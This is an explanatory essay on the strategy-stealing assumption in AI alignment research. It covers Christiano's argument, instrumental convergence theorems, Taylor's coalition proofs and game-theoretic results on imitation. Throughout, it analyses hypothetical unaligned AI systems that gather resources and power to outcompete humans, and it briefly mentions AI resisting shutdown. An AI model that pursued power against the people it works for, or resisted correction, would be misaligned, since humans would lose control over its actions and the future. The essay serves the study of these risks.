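# Can strategies for gaining resources be copied by agents with different goals?

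## What does it mean to copy another agent's strategy for gaining resources?

The strategy-stealing assumption comes from research on AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to try to do what people want. It holds that agents with different goals can compete for resources on roughly equal terms, because the methods for gaining resources do not depend much on what the resources are for. Money is the plainest case. Suppose an AI system runs a profitable business and intends to spend the profits on something that no human wants. An equally capable system that works for people could run the same sort of business in the same way and put the profits into a different bank account. Paul Christiano named the assumption and used the bank account example in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019).

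An agent's terminal goal is what it wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal, which is how most people want money. Agents with very different terminal goals often share instrumental ones, which alignment researchers call instrumental convergence. *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of an introduction to AI safety, gives the example of an AI that wants to invent a better solar cell and therefore comes to want resources, influence and freedom from human control. Christiano's claim is about what he calls flexible influence, meaning resources and power whose owner can decide later how to use them. Savings are flexible in this sense, but a factory that can only make paperclips is not. An AI is aligned if it tries to do what the people it works for want, and unaligned if it pursues something else. Both words describe a system's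 aims, not its ability, so the two systems in the business example can be equally capable.

### The argument from game theory

The name comes from an old argument about two-player games such as Hex. In Hex, the players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to join a different pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain. The game cannot end in a draw, because a full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player. So one player must be able to force a win.

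Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. Then the first player could put a stone anywhere, ignore it, and answer each later move as the second player's strategy prescribes (with the board reflected, since the players connect different sides). If the strategy calls for the cell that the ignored stone occupies, the first player puts a stone somewhere else. The extra stone does no harm, because in Hex a player's own stones can never break that player's chain. The first player could therefore force a win as well, but two players cannot both win. So the second player has no winning strategy, and the first player must have one.

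This works only because both players have the same moves available with the same results, and because an extra move never hurts. Go, as usually played, fails the first condition because White gets bonus points for moving second. Chess fails the second because in some positions the player who has to move would be better off passing.

The strategy-stealing argument establishes only that if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player would have one too. "Stealing" is a poor word for this, because nobody in the argument watches an opponent and copies what they do, and the strategy supposedly stolen turns out not to exist. Literal copying would often be a bad way to play, since someone who repeats an opponent's moves is always one move behind. If a first strike decides the outcome, repeating it afterwards is no use.

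Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote many of the comments under Christiano's essay, suggested "strategy matching" as a name without the connotation of theft. Christiano replied that "strategy stealing" in game theory does not usually involve actual stealing either. He had in mind an aligned AI that uses whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find its strategy, rather than one that observes the unaligned AI and repeats its actions.

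Christiano took only the appeal to symmetry from Hex. If two sides act at the same time and have the same options with the same results, neither can have a strategy that the other lacks. A contest over the long-run future otherwise differs from Hex, because it has many players who act at the same time and each end up with a share rather than a win or a loss. The rules of Hex guarantee the symmetry, except that one player moves first, but outside a game somebody has to argue for it, and Christiano labels it an assumption.

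### Christiano's assumption and his reasons for it

The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. In Christiano's example, an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%, divided into 99 groups with 1% each. If every group can acquire influence as effectively as the AI, then all hundred parties should expect to finish with the same amount, so humans as a whole should expect to finish with 99%. Without the assumption, this conclusion does not follow, because the AI might have a way of growing that none of the 99 groups can use.

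The claim covers only "similarly sized" groups, so it does not imply that a small group can do what a large one does. It specifies "flexible" influence because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants only paperclips can start making them at any time, whereas humans need to keep their influence while they decide what they want. Christiano agreed that this difference was the central issue when Wei Dai pressed him on it. The assumption is that a good plan for achieving a particular long-term effect can be turned into a good plan for acquiring influence that can be used for anything.

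He offered no proof and wrote that no clean argument exists. His case starts from a rough model in which the long-term outcome depends on which outcomes are physically achievable and how much influence each set of preferences has. He thinks people today can do little about what is achievable, since that depends mostly on distant stars. Settling space sooner would bring more resources within reach, but present decisions change the date by decades, while astronomical events take millions of millennia. He also expects groups with different preferences to eventually reach efficient outcomes, where no available change would suit everybody better. Many different outcomes are efficient, and which one comes about depends on how much influence each set of preferences has. So people affect the far future mainly by shifting that influence or by causing extinction.

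Control of resources is one of the main things that determine how much influence an agent's preferences have today. Christiano thinks most ways of gathering resources are like earning money, in that an aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one would do and give the resources to someone else.

The step about efficient outcomes is open to question. Wei Dai pointed out that expecting efficiency means expecting coordination to be easy, at least in the long run, and that it might be hard, especially on a cosmic scale. He did not claim to know which it would be. If coordination is hard, the future would depend on more than how much each party holds. Conflict would waste some of the resources, and a party that minds the waste less could gain from that.

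Christiano himself noted that some strategies do not work by gathering resources. A parliament might have obscure rules that let skilled operators advance one set of values, while people with other values could find no equivalent manoeuvre. Those people could respond only as a group, by keeping open the option of setting up a different parliament, and he was unsure whether even that would let them match the strategy. Money is therefore a favourable example. It shows that some strategies carry over from one goal to another almost unchanged, but not how much those strategies would matter in a real struggle for influence.

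### How the idea developed

Christiano had earlier made a related comparison for a different purpose in *Scalable AI control*, which aims to narrow the gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can serve other values. One of his examples is a learning system that gets its reward when a user presses a button. If the system plans parties better than the user does, it will learn to produce plans that look good to the user, which need not be the best plans. If its own income depended on the parties, it would use its full ability to throw the most profitable party it could. The system has the same ability in both cases, but the user gets only part of the benefit in the first.

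Such a gap is hard to measure if some values are harder to satisfy than others. Making paperclips is easier than making a society flourish, so an AI that served people perfectly could still look worse by this measure than one that made paperclips. Christiano avoided this problem by comparing systems on the instrumental subgoals that many values share. He thought that closing the gap for those subgoals alone would be good for safety, because he expected catastrophes to come mostly from AI systems that fail to pursue those subgoals effectively on people's behalf.

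In *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, framed this in terms of shares of power. She wrote that the subgoals many values have in common are mostly about gaining power, so if the most effective pursuit of them favours humans, humans will keep a high percentage of the world's power. Unless somebody damages the world so badly that no one can ever settle space, she argued, the percentage of the universe's resources that humans get should be close to the percentage of power they hold when settlement begins. Christiano's later arithmetic with 99% and 1% depends on this link between near-term competition and the very long run. Taylor also proposed estimating what kinds of power an unaligned AI would pursue, then designing an aligned AI to acquire the same kinds for its user, which is close to copying, though she did not call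 it that.

Her next post, *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, formalised the idea. She modelled the contest as a game in which the players divide a fixed total, and proved that a sufficiently large majority can secure a share proportional to its size by splitting into groups that each copy the minority's strategy. She cautioned that outside the model, agents start from different positions, and what an agent should do to gain resources depends on its position, so it is not obvious how one agent could adapt another's policy to its own circumstances. Christiano's 2019 essay starts from Taylor's conclusion and names the assumption needed to apply it to the real world.

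### Whether the assumption holds

Christiano says his assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation for people to act on while they study the ways it could fail. He lists eleven. The most important, in his view, is that people may be able to build capable AI but not aligned AI, in which case most of them could not use AI to gain influence for themselves. He considers several of the others minor and is unsure about the rest. He concedes that someone who found enough failures might stop treating the assumption as a default. He also doubts that a large majority would have to depend on it in practice, since a majority can often stop a minority from doing something harmful. That last point, if correct, is reassuring about the future but doesn't support the assumption.

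A reviewer who posts as TurnTrout thought the list seemed like a grab-bag and wanted more on what the failures have in common. In another comment, Lukas Finnveden sorted nine of the eleven failures by cause. Some arise because influence is easier to gather for some goals than for others. Others arise because the total being contested isn't fixed, so an agent can gain by threatening to destroy part of it. The rest arise because humans want things besides long-run influence, such as staying alive.

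Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI and rationality, reviewed the essay and drew the opposite conclusion from the same list. He praised it as even-handed and thought it had persuaded him that the assumption is mostly false. He thought an unaligned force would have so many strategic and tactical advantages that it would have more influence than its size would suggest, even in near-ideal conditions, and the events of 2020 had left him very doubtful that conditions would be anywhere near ideal.

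Christiano and Mowshowitz disagree more about how much the possible failures matter than about what they are. They also disagree about what would count as a good approximation. Christiano gives a case in which the AI puts all its resources into influencing the future while humans put in a tenth of theirs, and the AI's share of influence rises from 1% to about 10%. He regards this as a one-time advantage that leaves the rest of the reasoning intact, and humans do still hold about 90%. But the AI's share has grown tenfold, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that equal resources bring equal influence. Neither he nor Mowshowitz estimates the combined size of the failures, which makes the dispute difficult to settle.

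In a poll attached to the essay, readers gave the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on, and their answers lean towards Mowshowitz's view. Of the 23 visible answers, only four were above 50%, and the median was 28%. Mowshowitz chose 17%. The respondents were a small group of volunteers from one online forum, so the poll is some evidence of how the argument struck people who know the subject, but very little evidence about whether the assumption is true.

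The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised a different worry. He accepted that if people had solved alignment, controlled 99% of resources and were not fighting among themselves, they would probably keep at least 99%. But he was puzzled about how the world would get into that position, because he usually worries about scenarios where people fail to solve alignment and deploy the systems anyway.

Wei Dai thought that Christiano was in effect proposing a goal, which is to work on making the assumption true. He thought this goal makes sense only if the assumption is not too hard to make true and if a proportionate share of flexible influence would then be enough to get people most of what they really want. Otherwise, he wrote, it would make more sense to work on something else, such as coordinating the world's governments or gaining a lead big enough to prevent unaligned AI from arising.

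He doubted that influence is enough because some decisions may not be able to wait, and flexible influence is valuable because its owner can choose later. Dai suggested that a civilisation might have to make certain highly consequential choices early, measured by how much computing it has done rather than by date, and that a race for resources would use up the computing it could do before then. Finnveden thought the problem was narrower. In his view, working out how to cool computers better should do no harm, and the risk lies in learning things that bear on how to bargain with civilisations elsewhere that one can reason about but never contact.

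Christiano answered that he had meant the phrase as an assumption made for the sake of argument, as when someone defends an alignment scheme by saying it would lead to an acceptable outcome under that assumption. He agreed that the research goal could use a better name of its own. Dai then observed that, even as an assumption, the phrase combines the claim that humans can match an unaligned AI in gaining flexible influence with the claim that a future in which they do so would turn out acceptably. A person could accept the first claim and reject the second.

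## Do the same acquisition strategies serve different goals?

The claim that people can match an unaligned AI in gaining influence starts from the thesis of instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for a version of it in 2008. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares summarize his view in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), he expected most highly capable AI systems to have reasons to keep themselves running, keep their current goals and amass resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the thesis its usual form, listing five means: survival, unchanged goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He held that each would make success more likely for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

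Agents with different goals can use the same means because means work by cause and effect. A solar panel produces the same electricity whether its owner runs a hospital or a paperclip factory. Ends don't transfer in this way, since a warehouse full of paperclips is of little use to anyone who didn't want paperclips. An agent that copies another's methods of surviving or keeping its goals unchanged has to use them to protect itself and its own goals instead.

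In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis, that something would be useful to an agent and that the agent is likely to pursue it. He writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the money less than the time it would take to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent might pursue something only up to a point. He has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Showing that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe would require showing that AI systems will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad argues that the leading arguments don't establish this.

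Most of the debate is about these stronger claims, because they matter for judging how dangerous AI is. Copying depends first on the weakest claim, that what is useful to one agent is useful to another.

### An agent that gathers resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to turn Omohundro's intuition into theorems. Their model divides the universe into separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region and divides its resources among those actions. Some actions need resources, and some produce more than they use. The agent's score is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state, and it picks the sequence of actions that gives the highest score.

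Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one of the regions. Whether it interferes there depends on whether it has what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that may need resources up front but returns more than it uses. Their example is making solar panels, which eventually replace the energy used to make them. If the extra resources would let the agent do better in the other regions, every optimal plan takes something from the region it doesn't care about.

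The result still holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as it cares less about the region's state than about the gain from using its resources elsewhere. Suppose the agent can score 100 in the other regions without those resources and 130 with them. If the difference between the best and worst states of the region is worth less than 30 to the agent, every optimal plan takes resources from the region.

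Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits and the agent wants as many ones as possible. It can burn any bit, zero or one, to get a unit of energy, and it can use a unit of energy to flip another bit. If it is indifferent to a region and there are enough zeros elsewhere to flip, it burns every bit in that region except perhaps one. They don't discuss an agent that wants zeros, but it would strip the region just as thoroughly if there were enough ones elsewhere to flip, because burning a zero yields as much energy as burning a one. The second agent could therefore copy the first agent's strategy for gaining energy and change only what it did with the energy.

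Agents with different goals no longer share a strategy if one of them cares about the region, for instance because it works for the people who live there. Some writers had hoped that powerful AI systems would leave people in such regions alone or trade with them, since trade is also useful for many goals. In this model, an agent trades only while trade brings in more resources than force would.

The model contains only one agent, which is an important limit on what it can show about copying. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say it can handle other agents only by treating them as part of the environment, with reactions the agent can predict. The theorems can therefore show that two agents with different goals would both want a region's resources, but not what would happen if they competed for them. The model also assumes that the agent always finds the best plan, which no real system does.

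### Counting the goals that favour an option

Alexander Turner and colleagues took a more general approach in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and showed that in many environments most goals favour actions that keep options open. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the reasoning with the video game Pac-Man in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Suppose a game can end with Pac-Man being killed by a ghost, reaching a cherry or reaching an apple, and these endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. Death is worth 10 points in only two of the six possible orders. The other four favour staying alive, without any assumption that the player values survival itself.

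This kind of count depends heavily on how one divides up the outcomes, as Thorstad shows with an invented case. He replaces the single state of being shut down with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, and where it can only do something like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that agents will tend to enter it, so people could make AI systems safe by telling them about it. One could answer that any sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, and Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this answer. But if that is so, the number of states that an option leads to was never a good guide to how attractive the option is.

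Thorstad makes this point in response to arguments about AI refusing to be shut down, but it also applies to copying. Even if an asset opens up many possibilities, an agent has reason to copy the strategy for gaining it only if the agent wants some of those possibilities.

The count also depends on how an agent gets from a goal to an action. Turner and Tadepalli extended the earlier results to agents that don't find the best action, as long as they are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing the goal can change what they choose. Suppose every setting of the goal that leads to the smaller set of outcomes (here, death) can be rearranged in *n* different ways that lead to the larger set, and no two settings produce the same rearrangement. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller. In the Pac-Man case, *n* is two. A player that walks into the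 ghost whatever its goal is isn't retargetable, and counting goals doesn't help predict what it will do.

Whether an AI takes a dangerous plan depends on how it chooses as well as on which plans are possible. People who worry about AI sometimes describe convergence as a fact about the set of possible plans that holds however an AI thinks. They argue that most plans that would achieve something very hard, such as a major scientific advance, are dangerous, so an AI that achieves it will probably have done something dangerous. The world may well make safe plans harder to find or more likely to fail, but this conclusion still needs an assumption about which plans an AI tends to pick, because an AI could accept the lower odds. Whether an AI matches a rival also depends on how it chooses. An AI that refuses to lie can use money for as many purposes as one that lies freely, but it has fewer ways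 of getting it.

### Goals drawn at random

Gallow asks what one could predict about a superintelligent agent while knowing nothing about what it wants. He assigns every possible history of the world a random number for how much the agent likes it. No history is favored in advance, and knowing how much the agent likes one history doesn't help predict how much it likes any other. So for any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one.

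He does find three biases when there are more options or several choices in a row. The agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance, keep its current desires, and allow more choices later. The lean towards certainty comes from averaging. An act with a known result is worth what that result is worth, whereas a gamble on four equally likely results is worth their average, and averages vary less. If the values come from a bell curve, the gamble's value varies half as much as the sure thing's, so the gamble is less likely to be the best option and also less likely to be the worst.

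Gallow finds no bias towards the items on Bostrom's list, except for keeping goals unchanged. The bias towards having later choices can even work against survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires will usually play.

These results count against the idea of convergence less than they seem to. Even when every complete plan is equally likely to be best, the best plan can be much more likely to start with one step than with another. Suppose an agent can have one of ten prizes. One is free, and the other nine cost money that the agent has to earn first. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite and earning the money is no burden, then every plan is equally likely to be best, but nine times out of ten the best plan starts with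 earning money.

The lean towards later choices that Gallow describes covers this example. His own examples leave out acts that make later acts more effective without adding to their number, such as getting better tools. His proofs apply to decisions that include such acts, but they still assume that how much an agent values one history is independent of how much it values an almost identical one. This is a strange way to model a goal, because an agent that wants paperclips should value two worlds with a million paperclips about equally, even if the last paperclip was made a day later in one of them. When similar worlds have similar value, being able to push the world further in any direction should be useful for many more goals. Gallow is still right that an agent has to weigh this benefit against what it gives up to get the tools.

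Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found more truth in the thesis using weaker assumptions about how goals are drawn. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the set in every direction, so that the agent could do better whatever its goals, the agent chooses it with probability one. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to extending the set in this way, though he admits that this claim involves quite a bit of idealisation.

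In most real choices, each option offers something the other lacks. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such options and still predict which of them an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof uses a case where an agent can have either a veto or a boost. With ten possible outcomes, the veto lets the agent rule out one and leaves the other nine equally likely. The boost makes one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives it a 25% chance.

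An agent that would be happy with anything except one particular disaster prefers the veto, because the boost would leave it with about an 8% chance of that disaster. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the boost, because the veto would give it only an 11% chance of getting that outcome. This makes copying difficult, because people who mostly want to avoid a few catastrophes might be badly served by gathering the kind of power that suits an AI with a single goal.

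Near-absolute power is an exception, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome suits almost any goal. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of getting such power. It may be much less informative in a world with many powerful parties, where nobody can hope to control everything and trying to would be risky. Christiano's picture of a hundred groups with equal shares is such a world, so the thesis is least useful for predicting what rivals will do in the situation he had in mind. His assumption could still hold, because people can match a strategy they did not foresee.

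### Hedging between kinds of power

Taylor had already made an informal version of the point about trade-offs in *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*. She wrote that power has several dimensions, and that some kinds of power are more useful for some values than for others. In her example, the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and people disagree about which in a way that no evidence will settle. Each person buys solar panels that absorb light of the color they expect. It makes little sense to ask how much power somebody has in total, because the answer depends on which color the sun turns.

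An AI that buys panels for a user should buy green ones if the user expects a green sun. Taylor proposed that if the user hasn't decided, or the AI can't find out what the user believes, the AI should divide the user's budget in the same proportions as everyone's combined purchases. If 60% of all panels bought absorb green, the AI should spend 60% of the user's budget on green panels and 40% on blue.

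Suppose people buy 1,000 panels in all, each at the same price, and the user buys 100 of them. Under Taylor's rule, the user buys 60 of the 600 green panels and 40 of the 400 blue. The table compares this with two other ways of spending the same money, while everyone else keeps their 540 green and 360 blue panels.

| What the user buys | Share of energy if the sun turns green | Share of energy if the sun turns blue |
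|---|---|---|
| 60 green, 40 blue | 60 of 600 panels (10%) | 40 of 400 panels (10%) |
| 50 green, 50 blue | 50 of 590 panels (8.5%) | 50 of 410 panels (12.2%) |
| 100 green | 100 of 640 panels (15.6%) | 0 of 360 panels (0%) |

An even split is a bet on blue, even though it looks more neutral than 60 to 40. Only the split that matches the whole market gives the user the same share of the energy either way. A buyer who thought green was 60% likely and wanted the largest share on average would choose the same split, so a user who hedges is in effect acting on the belief that everyone's purchases imply. Taylor concluded that an AI doesn't always need good judgement about hard-to-settle questions, provided that it can estimate what its competitors are acting on.

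Hedging substantially reduces the energy that a user with a firm belief can expect. A user who is certain of a green sun but still hedges by buying 60 green panels gets 10% of the energy instead of 15.6%, a loss of more than a third. Even a user who is only 90% sure of green would get about 14% on average by buying only green panels, though a user who doesn't hedge risks ending up with nothing. Taylor accepted that her rule does worse than acting on definite beliefs, but claimed that it lets users keep the relative position they started with.

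She extended the rule to discount rates, which express how much less an agent cares about benefits the later they come, and so work rather like beliefs about which times matter. If everyone together puts 70% of their investment into projects that pay off this century and 30% into later ones, a user who does likewise keeps the same share in both periods. Agents may also disagree about which parts of the universe are best to settle, and a user with no view can spread their efforts in the same proportions as everyone else. Here too, hedging costs users with settled preferences money, since someone who cares only about this century would spend 30% of theirs on returns they don't want.

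Hedging works only if the power gained grows with the amount spent. Ten per cent of the panels yield ten per cent of the energy, but if whoever invested the most in a technology controlled all of it, a user with a tenth of the investment would get nothing. The AI must also know what kinds of power exist and roughly how much its competitors are investing in each. This looks easy in Taylor's example because there are only two kinds of panel and she gives the proportions.

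### How much overlap copying needs

Defending copying doesn't require showing that most intelligent agents will seek power. If an unaligned AI had no interest in resources, people would have no acquisition strategy to match. If it did want resources, the argument would depend on whether the ones it gathered were also useful to people. Gallow's and Thorstad's doubts about what AI systems will pursue therefore do little to weaken this part of Christiano's argument. Tarsney's veto and boost example is a stronger challenge, because both agents want power but neither has much use for the kind the other wants.

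The overlap has to be large but not complete. Suppose an AI spends 90% of its budget on energy, computers and savings, and the rest on machines that can only make paperclips. People with the same budget could match the 90% and spend the remainder on something they like. They could fall behind if the AI could gain a lot of influence through means that are of little use to anyone with human goals. Money, energy and computing power don't seem to be like that, since people already use all three for many purposes. But none of these theorems measures how much a real contest would depend on such general-purpose means, and finding out would require looking at particular strategies instead of at all the goals an agent could have.

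## What does game theory guarantee to a majority that copies?

A majority has no obvious guarantee of keeping its share of resources, even when every party wants the same ones. Jessica Taylor looked for such a guarantee in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* and proved two theorems about an idealised contest she calls a unit-sum game.

### Taylor's model

Each of *n* players picks an action without seeing what the others pick. Each player's share depends on all these actions and on a fact about the world that nobody controls and the players may not know, such as the colour the sun will turn in Taylor's solar panel example. No share is negative, and the shares add up to one. The game is symmetric if no player has a special position, meaning that when two players swap actions, they also swap shares and everybody else's share stays the same.

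The formula for symmetry in Taylor's post contains a mistake. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, found the same formula in a 1986 paper by Dasgupta and Maskin, and proved that with three or more players, the formula makes all their payoffs equal. In a unit-sum game, every player would then always get 1/*n*, so there would be nothing to compete for. Taylor's proofs use symmetry in the ordinary sense, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

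A coalition is a group of players who choose their actions together. Its policy assigns a probability to each combination of its members' actions, so the members can toss a coin in private and all act on the result. Taylor asked what share a coalition can expect whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

Her first theorem is that in some symmetric games any majority, however slim, can take almost everything. Suppose a hundred players each name a whole number from 1 to 100, and those who name the most popular number split the total equally. (In a tie, the lower number wins.) Fifty-one players secretly pick a number at random and all name it, which makes it the most popular. Each of the other 49 has a 1 in 100 chance of naming it too, and would then get at most 1/52 of the total, so together they can expect less than 1%. With more numbers to choose from, their expected share approaches zero.

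So no strategy can guarantee a minority a substantial share in every such game, even if it has 49% of the players. But the majority's success in this example depends on keeping the number secret. If the other 49 players found it out, they would all name it and take 49% of the total.

### The guarantee from copying

The second theorem holds in every symmetric unit-sum game. If a coalition knows the other players' policy and outnumbers them by at least *k* to 1, where *k* is a whole number, it can secure an expected share of at least *k*/(*k* + 1).

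To prove this, Taylor treats everyone outside the coalition as a single minority. The coalition divides itself into *k* groups of the same size as the minority, and any members left over can do whatever they like. Each group then makes its own random draw from the minority's policy. For example, if the minority tosses a coin to choose between two plans, each group tosses its own coin to choose between the same two.

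There are now *k* + 1 groups of equal size with the same policy, so by symmetry they all expect the same share, whatever the unknown fact is. These shares can't add up to more than one, so the minority, as one of these groups, expects at most 1/(*k* + 1), and the coalition expects the rest.

With 99 players against one, *k* is 99. If each of the 99 copies the one player's policy, each of the hundred players expects 1%, so the 99 together expect 99%, as in Christiano's example.

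When the minority doesn't divide evenly into the majority, the guarantee is less than the majority's share of the players. The table shows examples with a hundred players.

| Players in the majority | Copies of the minority | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 50% |
| 60 | 1 | 50% |
| 66 | 1 | 50% |
| 75 | 3 | 75% |
| 85 | 5 | 83.3% |
| 97 | 32 | 97.0% |
| 99 | 99 | 99% |

### A majority that loses

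The shortfall in the table could have come from a weakness in the proof rather than a real disadvantage. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, at first thought the theorem showed little more than that a majority need not lose a fair game, but he then found that a majority can lose one.

The simplest version of his game, which another reader suggested, has five players who each choose red or blue. Those who choose the less common colour win. Each loser pays 1, and the winners split the money equally. Suppose two players form a team and choose different colours. The other three can either all choose the same colour or split two to one.

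If all three choose blue, there are four blues and one red. The red player collects 4 and the teammate pays 1, so the team of two gains 3 and the other three lose 3. If the three split into two blues and one red, there are three blues and two reds. The blues pay 3 in all, and each red player collects 1.5. The team collects 1.5 and pays 1, so it gains 0.5 and the other three together lose 0.5. The results are the same with the colours reversed. The three therefore lose at least 0.5 whatever they do, even if they see the other side's choices first.

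Adding 1 to each player's payoff and dividing by five turns this into a unit-sum game. The three players' best result becomes (3 − 0.5)/5, or half the total. They make up 60% of the players but can get only 50% of the total, which is the share Taylor's theorem guarantees.

Two of the three players can copy the opposing pair by choosing different colours, and they do as well as that pair. The third player then has to choose one of the two colours, which makes that colour the more common one, so it loses. A majority is not always at a disadvantage in this game. With seven players, a team of four can choose two reds and two blues and beat the other three.

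Armstrong's general version has as many colours as the minority has members, and the majority never gets more than the theorem guarantees. With 34 colours, for instance, 66 players out of a hundred can get only half. So nobody can improve the guarantee without assuming more about the game. The gap between the majority's share of the players and its guaranteed share can be large when the sides are close in size. It is small when the majority is much larger, because the leftover players are then a tiny part of the majority. In Christiano's case of 99 to 1, there are no leftover players.

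### When the total can shrink

The proof also requires a fixed total. If the total can shrink, copying can protect the majority's share relative to the minority's without protecting the amount the majority ends up with. Suppose a hundred groups can each use a method of gaining resources, and each group's use destroys 0.5% of the original total. If one group uses it and the other 99 copy, half of the total is destroyed. The 99 still hold 99% of what remains, but that is only 49.5% of the original total.

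Wei Dai raised this problem in a discussion headed *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. He was responding to the claim that if people had solved alignment, those who care mainly about the long run would be competing for a nearly fixed total, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay (a hypothetical physical event that would destroy everything it reached). Dai thought that settling space might be more like a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone rushes to take a shared resource and ruins part of it. A large war could also destroy some of what the parties were fighting over. Even the possibility of war breaks the assumption of a fixed total, because one side can threaten to start one.

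### Knowing the minority's policy

The theorem lets the majority choose its policy after learning the minority's, but a majority that fully understands the game doesn't need this. Feldman notes in *A Prescriptive Approach for Playing Games* that when two sides compete for a fixed total and neither learns the other's actual choices in advance, knowing the probabilities with which an opponent will act gives no advantage. This follows from the minimax theorem, which shows that a single policy can guarantee as much against every opponent as the best tailored reply gets against the toughest one. So 99 players who understood the game could work out a policy that secured 99% whatever the other player did.

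When the minority knows something about the world that the majority doesn't, the majority can benefit from that knowledge by copying, but only if it knows the minority's policy. Suppose a hundred people with equal budgets buy solar panels before the sun turns green or blue. One of them knows that it will turn green and buys only green panels. The other 99 don't know this and each spend 60% on green and 40% on blue. When the sun turns green, the one who knew has about 1.7% of the energy instead of 1%. If the 99 had known this buyer's plan, they could have bought only green panels too and kept 99% of the energy, without learning anything about the sun.

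The majority also has to keep its own choices secret, and Taylor worried that a small coalition could spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. She answered that each copying group is the same size as the minority, so none has to share a secret among more players than the minority does. This addresses the problem of group size, but the theorem still assumes that the minority can't see what the groups have chosen.

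Even a little information about a player's move can help an opponent greatly reduce that player's chance of winning. Feldman describes work with Alon and others on games that one side either wins or loses. Suppose a player can guarantee a win half the time by choosing moves at random. An opponent who learns one well-chosen yes-or-no fact about the move can cut that chance to a quarter or less, and a second such fact can cut it to a sixteenth.

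### Copying from past moves

In practice, a copier is more likely to see an opponent's past moves than the probabilities with which it will choose its next one. Game theorists have studied this case mostly in symmetric games that two players repeat many times. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper took up the subject in *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010) after an experiment in which people played against computer programs in a simulated market with two firms. On average, the people easily beat every program except one, which copied the move of whoever had done better in the previous round.

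Duersch and colleagues asked how badly this rule could do against the toughest possible opponent, one that knows exactly what the copier will do, plans indefinitely far ahead and cares only about getting more than the copier. They proved that this opponent can build an unlimited lead only if the game contains a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, where every move loses to some other move. In that game, a copier who starts with rock loses to paper, switches to paper, loses to scissors, and keeps losing every round.

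Games without such a cycle include the paper's models of an arms race and of a shared resource that two users can deplete. In both models, each move has a fixed strength, and a player's lead in a round is the difference between the two moves' strengths. As a result, however many rounds they play, the copier never falls behind the opponent in total by more than the biggest lead possible in a single round.

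Suppose the possible strengths are 0, 3 and 5, and the copier starts at 0. The opponent can play 3 to lead by 3, then play 5 to add 2 to its lead, because the copier has moved up to 3. The total lead is 5, the same as if the opponent had played 5 at once. Once the copier also reaches 5, the opponent has no stronger move left. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (2013) gives the same limit for tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move whether or not it did better. A tit-for-tat player follows the opponent back down to 0, but the opponent loses its lead of 5 by going down first, so climbing again only makes up the loss.

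A copier can keep up with an opponent and still do badly. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, both get nothing. An opponent who wants to beat a copier drives straight in the first round while the copier swerves, and leads by 3. The copier then drives straight forever, so the opponent never increases the lead, but both get nothing in every later round when they could have had 3 each. In the arms race model, two equally armed countries have no advantage over each other and both pay for the weapons.

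Ueda (2022), in *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies*, extended some of this to games with more than two players. A player who copies whoever earned the most in the last round does at least as well on average, in the long run, as each of the others. This holds when every set of actions includes one that never earns less than the rest as long as everybody keeps to that set. An example is the public goods game, in which players decide whether to pay into a fund that benefits them all. Those who refuse to pay never earn less than those who pay, so a copier can keep up by refusing too, although everyone may be worse off if nobody pays. Armstrong's colour game fails the condition because a player who joins the winning colour can make it the losing one.

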